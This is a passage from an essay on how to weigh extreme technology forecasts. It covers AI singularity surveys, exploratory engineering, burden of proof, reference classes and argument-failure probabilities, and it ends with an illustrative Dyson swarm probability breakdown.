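The panel also forecast how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised. On average, experts gave AI a 35 percent chance of being a technology of the century, like electricity, a 24 percent chance of being a technology of the millennium, like agriculture, and an 11 percent chance of reaching the top level, which includes the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers. A singularity would presumably belong at the top level, so these forecasters consider it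 unlikely by 2040 but far from negligible.

Their views had changed little since the summer of 2025. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.2 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.4. The survey closed in May, before METR's report and most of the mathematical results that impressed Aaronson, so the median forecasts may now be for earlier dates.

Forecasts of explosive economic growth are rarer. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) and its partners surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public about the US economy. This is the survey whose growth forecasts Binder disputes. The economists gave a low probability to annual GDP growth above 7 percent in 2050, even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030.

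The closest equivalent for industry in space is the Metaculus question about a Dyson swarm. Its forecast of 0.3 percent was made before AI had solved any of the Millennium Problems.

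## How should a forecast that rests on physical possibility be weighed?

The plans for Dyson swarms and self-replicating probes are examples of exploratory engineering, a method Eric Drexler also used to study nanotechnology. It can establish a lower bound on what a future industry could do, but a forecast needs other evidence for when this would happen, what it would cost and why anyone would start.

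### What exploratory engineering can establish

Exploratory engineers start with a rough design, as ordinary engineers do, but stop there because the tools for making the product don't exist yet. They use the design to learn what better tools could produce. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes Drexler's example of rockets. In the early twentieth century nobody knew how to build a large aerospace vehicle, but engineers understood how rockets work and could estimate the strength and weight of a well-made aluminium structure. That was enough for them to conclude that a multistage rocket could reach orbit.

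Showing that a design is physically possible sets a lower bound on what later engineers could achieve. If the design would work with known materials, engineers with better ones can do at least as well. To avoid setting the bound too high, Drexler's rules in his textbook *Nanosystems* (1992) exclude any device that would break the second law of thermodynamics or need a material stronger than accepted physical models allow. Phoenix quotes these rules in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*. He sees the method as a bridge between science and engineering, and thinks Drexler is too modest about it.

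Some parts of the plan for launching probes to other galaxies meet Drexler's rules better than others. A lower bound needs a design that someone can check, but Armstrong and Sandberg support their 30-gram replicator with a comparison to acorns. Binder's ten-day solar power system comes closer to meeting that standard because he listed its materials and the energy needed to make them.

The history of rockets also shows what the method leaves out. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published his analysis of spaceflight by rocket in 1903, and the first satellite reached orbit in 1957. He could not have predicted from his equations that this would take 54 years, that military missile programmes would pay for much of the work, or that people would land on the Moon six times and then not return for more than half a century.

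Robin Hanson makes the same complaint about nanotechnology in *My Critique Of Drexler*. He accepts that physics allows factories that work atom by atom, but points out that this is consistent with technology growing at today's pace for a few more centuries, or at a tenth of that pace for millennia. He guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 percent of the way in 27 years and had one to three centuries to go. A reader replied that this might be right if human minds did the work, but that machine intelligence could speed it up. Forecasters who expect a singularity would agree with the reader, but they then have to base their estimate of the speed on something other than physics.

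Drexler himself has written that revolutionary results "will not come quickly", and that the greatest obstacles are institutional rather than technical. Even the lower bound on what is physically possible can remain in dispute for decades. Open Philanthropy found little consensus about whether atomically precise manufacturing is feasible, how anyone would develop it, or when.

Phoenix says that scientists who doubt such a design should either find a specific error or say "I don't know". That is a good rule for anyone who calls a design impossible, but a design without known errors may still not work, since reviewers may have checked only a few of its parts.

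Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of a book that Drexler co-wrote, mentions that the method can leave people feeling they know less about the future than before, because it rules out a few futures and opens up many more.

### How "if" becomes "then"

The philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, thinks that much writing about future technology begins with a remote possibility and ends by treating it as something that demands attention now. For example, it is reasonable to say that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Some advocates shorten this to the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. They have dropped the "if", although nobody has shown that the research can succeed. The blog post *Against nanoethics* makes the same point about molecular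 nanotechnology.

Wissner-Gross suggests that if people could soon build near-light-speed probes, other civilizations might have reason to worry, and so may have to make contact within ten years. The prediction of contact is no more likely than the premise that people could soon build such probes, however urgent it sounds.

Nordmann distinguishes what is physically possible (it breaks no law of nature) from what is technically possible (people can build it). He contrasts speculative technology with climate change, where the public asked whether the warming trend was real before asking what to do about it.

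In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) criticises extrapolated trends most of all. In 2002, paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. According to notes from a workshop, at this rate the interfaces might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann called this fanciful because patients had to concentrate hard to send each bit.

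The forecast missed its date, but in 2023 two Californian teams reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. They got around the obstacle by reading signals from parts of the brain that control speech, so patients only had to try to talk. Nordmann was right that the trend line alone proved nothing, but he was too confident that the obstacle he saw would continue to block progress.

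### Who has to prove what?

Thorstad holds that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that without it people should consider a singularity unlikely. A commenter on Harris's summary asked what evidence, short of a singularity itself, would convince Thorstad.

Bayes' rule makes the demand more exact. Suppose some evidence is 100 times as likely if a forecast is true as if it is false. Someone who initially gave the forecast a 1 in 1,000 chance should now give it about 9 percent. Someone who started at 1 in 10 should now give it about 92 percent. They agree about the evidence but reach very different probabilities, so the dispute over the burden of proof is mostly about which probability to start from.

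Karnofsky has argued that every view about when people will settle the galaxy implies something strange. If they begin this century, we live at an extraordinary moment. If they begin in 100,000 years, we still live remarkably close to the start, since that delay is only a hundred-thousandth of the galaxy's age. If they never begin, something has to hold technology back permanently, which is also a bold prediction. This is a good answer to anyone who treats an unchanging world as the safe default for the distant future. But it doesn't favour twenty years over 100,000, so it can't by itself support a forecast of a fast singularity.

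Nordmann thinks some futurists reverse the burden of proof. He quotes Nick Bostrom, who wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI "is making a big assumption", and accuses him of treating a lack of certainty as if it made both outcomes equally likely. But Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility, and progress in AI since then has made that look like good advice. Nordmann's objection still applies to anyone who infers how likely something is from the fact that nobody has proved it impossible.

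How absurd a claim sounds says little about whether it is possible, because absurdity mostly reflects unfamiliarity. LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* recommends the method partly because it can show that capabilities which seem absurd may be achievable. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis sounded absurd to many people a few years ago, and a perpetual-motion machine still does, but physics rules out only the machine.

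High stakes are a reason to examine a claim sooner. The larger the possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned NASA before the fatal 1986 launch without large statistical trials to support them. One objection is that this principle would forbid almost anything if the imagined disaster were big enough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. High stakes affect how much attention a forecast deserves, but they don't make it more probable. For example, a 3 percent chance of an industrial explosion might justify a lot of planning even though the explosion is unlikely.

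### Choosing similar cases

One starting point is the outside view, which means ignoring the details of a case and asking how similar cases turned out. It is hard to decide which cases are similar. In the discussion under Harris's summary, one commenter noted that electricity, computers, cars and aeroplanes arguably brought no large acceleration in economic growth. Another, replying to Thorstad's doubts, said that accelerating growth had been normal for most of human history.

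The table shows how much the choice changes the estimated chance that growth will soon become many times faster. The estimates use Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so that none of them is exactly zero. The 30 failed dates are an invented round number.

| Similar cases | Record | Chance of a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, cars, aeroplanes and computers | 0 of 4 | 17 percent |
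| The same, plus farming and steam power | 2 of 6 | 38 percent |
| Twenty-year periods since 10,000 BCE | 2 of 600 | 0.5 percent |
| Expired dates for a doomsday or singularity | 0 of 30 | 3 percent |

The same historical cases can support different forecasts, depending on how the time between them is measured. The jumps to farming and industry were so many years apart that another in any given twenty years is very unlikely. But another looks due if the gap is measured in doublings of world output. By Roodman's and Maddison's figures, output doubled about eight times between 10,000 BCE and 1700, and has doubled about eight times since. This comparison rests on only one completed gap, the one between farming and industry.

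The failed dates are also flawed evidence. People can compile a list of predicted doomsdays only if none of them happened, so the list would look the same in a dangerous world as in a safe one. A list of failed singularity dates is a little more informative, but people would probably stop keeping one if a single prediction came true.

Nordmann thought his own lifetime had brought less technological change than that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics. A reader replied with a list of around a hundred later changes, from heart pacemakers to the internet. The result of such a comparison depends largely on who picks the inventions, as it does with Kurzweil's milestones.

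No rule identifies the correct set of cases to compare with a forecast. A forecaster can reduce this problem by breaking the forecast into steps and finding cases for each one. For example, large construction projects are a reasonable guide to how long a launcher would take to build, and past bans on technology are a reasonable guide to whether governments would allow it.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

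A careful calculation can still mislead if people read its result as the probability of the event. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that it gives only the probability if the argument is sound. Let *X* be the event and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader puts the chance of a serious flaw at only one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given such a flaw at one in a thousand as well. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure, so nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

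*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme example. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would make a dangerous black hole. Even if his argument had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being flawed, and disaster had a one-in-a-billion chance of following from a flaw, the probability of disaster would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is tiny but still 10²² times his stated limit.

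An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the theory of his day did not include radioactive heat. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had the right theory, but their model neglected a reaction in lithium-7, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the intended 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric.

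An argument with more steps is more likely to contain an error. In one safety study for an earlier accelerator, the argument for a risk below two in a billion per year took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the reported risk. Researchers did notice a gap in the argument, but only after the machine had run for five years.

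Forecasts about a singularity combine economics, computer science, materials science and astronomy, and Nordmann warns that experts in such mixed fields have to take each other's results on trust. The errors already described vary widely in their consequences. Karnofsky's miscount of seconds barely changed his date, but Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule for Mercury leaves out heat that would melt the machines.

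Doubts about an argument move extreme estimates, high or low, towards the middle. Suppose a model gives a 95 percent chance that automated industry would double within two years. If the model has a 60 percent chance of being sound, and the doubling has a 10 percent chance if the model is unsound, the overall chance is 61 percent. With the same doubts, a forecast of 50 percent would change less.

*Probing the Improbable* recommends supporting a conclusion with independent arguments. If two arguments each have a 10 percent chance of failing for unrelated reasons, the chance that both fail is only 1 percent. If they share a method, as the two estimates of industrial doubling times partly do, the second adds much less support. The paper notes that its formula also applies to its own argument. Even with a 90 percent chance that its method is wrong, the risk in the first example would be about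 one in ten million, still a hundred times the original report's figure.

### A Dyson swarm within twenty years of full automation

Suppose machines have just become able to do every task in production. The probability that people or AI systems will be building a Dyson swarm within twenty years depends on what counts as building one. Here, a swarm counts as under construction once 10,000 square kilometres of collectors orbit the Sun and machines are adding more. At Earth's distance from the Sun, with a third of the light converted to usable power, that area would supply about 4.5 terawatts, a little less than a quarter of the world's present energy use.

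All the probabilities in the table are invented to show the method. The last two columns describe two possible worlds, which are equally likely in this example. In the fast world, AI goes far beyond human ability soon after full automation, while in the slow world it stays near the human level.

| Condition | Overall | Fast world | Slow world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known physics and materials are good enough | 90 percent | 90 percent | 90 percent |
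| Industry on Earth grows very fast for ten years | 50 percent | 80 percent | 20 percent |
| Someone wants the collectors enough to pay for them | 50 percent | 80 percent | 20 percent |
| Governments do not stop the project | 60 percent | 70 percent | 50 percent |
| Factories off Earth can make collectors from local rock | 40 percent | 70 percent | 10 percent |
| The first 10,000 square kilometres are ready in time | 60 percent | 90 percent | 30 percent |
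| All six | 3.2 percent | 25 percent | 0.05 percent |

Multiplying the overall figures gives 3.2 percent. This would be correct if the steps were independent, but they share a cause, so success at one makes the others more likely. Fast industrial growth is four times as likely in the fast world, so once it has happened, there is an 80 percent chance that we are in the fast world. The chance that someone will pay for collectors then rises from 50 to 68 percent, and the chances of the later steps rise too. The correct answer is the average of the results for the two worlds, or about 13 percent.

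There may also be more than one way to complete a step. If factories off Earth don't work, machines could make the collectors on Earth and launch them. Panels as light as Binder's, at 100 grams per square metre, would weigh a million tonnes. A rocket that carries 100 tonnes would need 10,000 flights to lift them into low orbit, and more fuel to move them into orbit around the Sun. Suppose this route has the same chances as the first, 70 percent in the fast world and 10 percent in the slow one, and that within each world the two routes succeed or fail independently. At least one then works 91 percent of the time in the fast world and 19 percent in the slow one, which raises the chance of a swarm to about 17 percent.

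So the same opinions about single steps can produce an answer of 3 or 17 percent. People can also lower a result unintentionally by adding steps. Someone who gives every step an 80 percent chance gets 26 percent with six steps and 7 percent with twelve, for the same event. If a step is split in two, each half should get a higher chance than the whole step had, but people seldom raise it enough.

The breakdown could be wrong as a whole, for example because it leaves out a necessary condition. If there is a 20 percent chance that the breakdown is wrong, and a swarm would then have only a 1 percent chance, the estimate falls from 17 to 13 percent.

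None of this gives a calendar date. If full automation had a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050, the 17 percent estimate would imply about a 7 percent chance of a swarm by 2070. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of AGI by 2050 at roughly 40 percent, but the survey's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so full automation would probably take longer.

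### Questions that separate good forecasts from weak ones

A reader can learn a lot about an extreme forecast by asking five questions:

- What process would bring the change about?
- What has to be true before the clock starts?
- Which step is slowest?
- How far does the result move if one assumption changes?
- What could we observe early on that would count against it?

Binder's doubling time of one to two years does well because Binder specifies the process (reinvesting output in new machines), the starting point (full automation) and the slowest large sector during the transition (electricity). Binder also gives doubling times with and without ordinary consumption, so readers who expect people to spend more or less can adjust the figure.

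Wissner-Gross's forecast, as reported, is weak. It names a machine but not the industry that would make it, and it doesn't identify the slowest step, so nobody can test how much the five-to-ten-year window depends on any given assumption. The claim that humanity "may" have the ability by then is also very hard to refute.

In the Dyson swarm example, the estimate depends far more on assumptions about AI than on assumptions about physics. If known physics and materials were certain to be good enough, the estimate would rise only from 17 to 18 percent. If the fast world had a 20 percent chance instead of 50, it would fall to 7 percent. Better evidence about what AI will be able to do after full automation would therefore change the forecast much more than another study of solar collectors.

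Electricity generation would provide an early test of whether we are in the fast world or the slow one. In Binder's transition model, it doubles in about four years. Suppose the chance that it has not doubled five years after full automation is 10 percent in the fast world and 80 percent in the slow one. If it had not doubled by then, the chance of being in the fast world would fall from 50 to 11 percent, and the chance of a swarm within the twenty years would fall from 17 percent to less than 4 percent.
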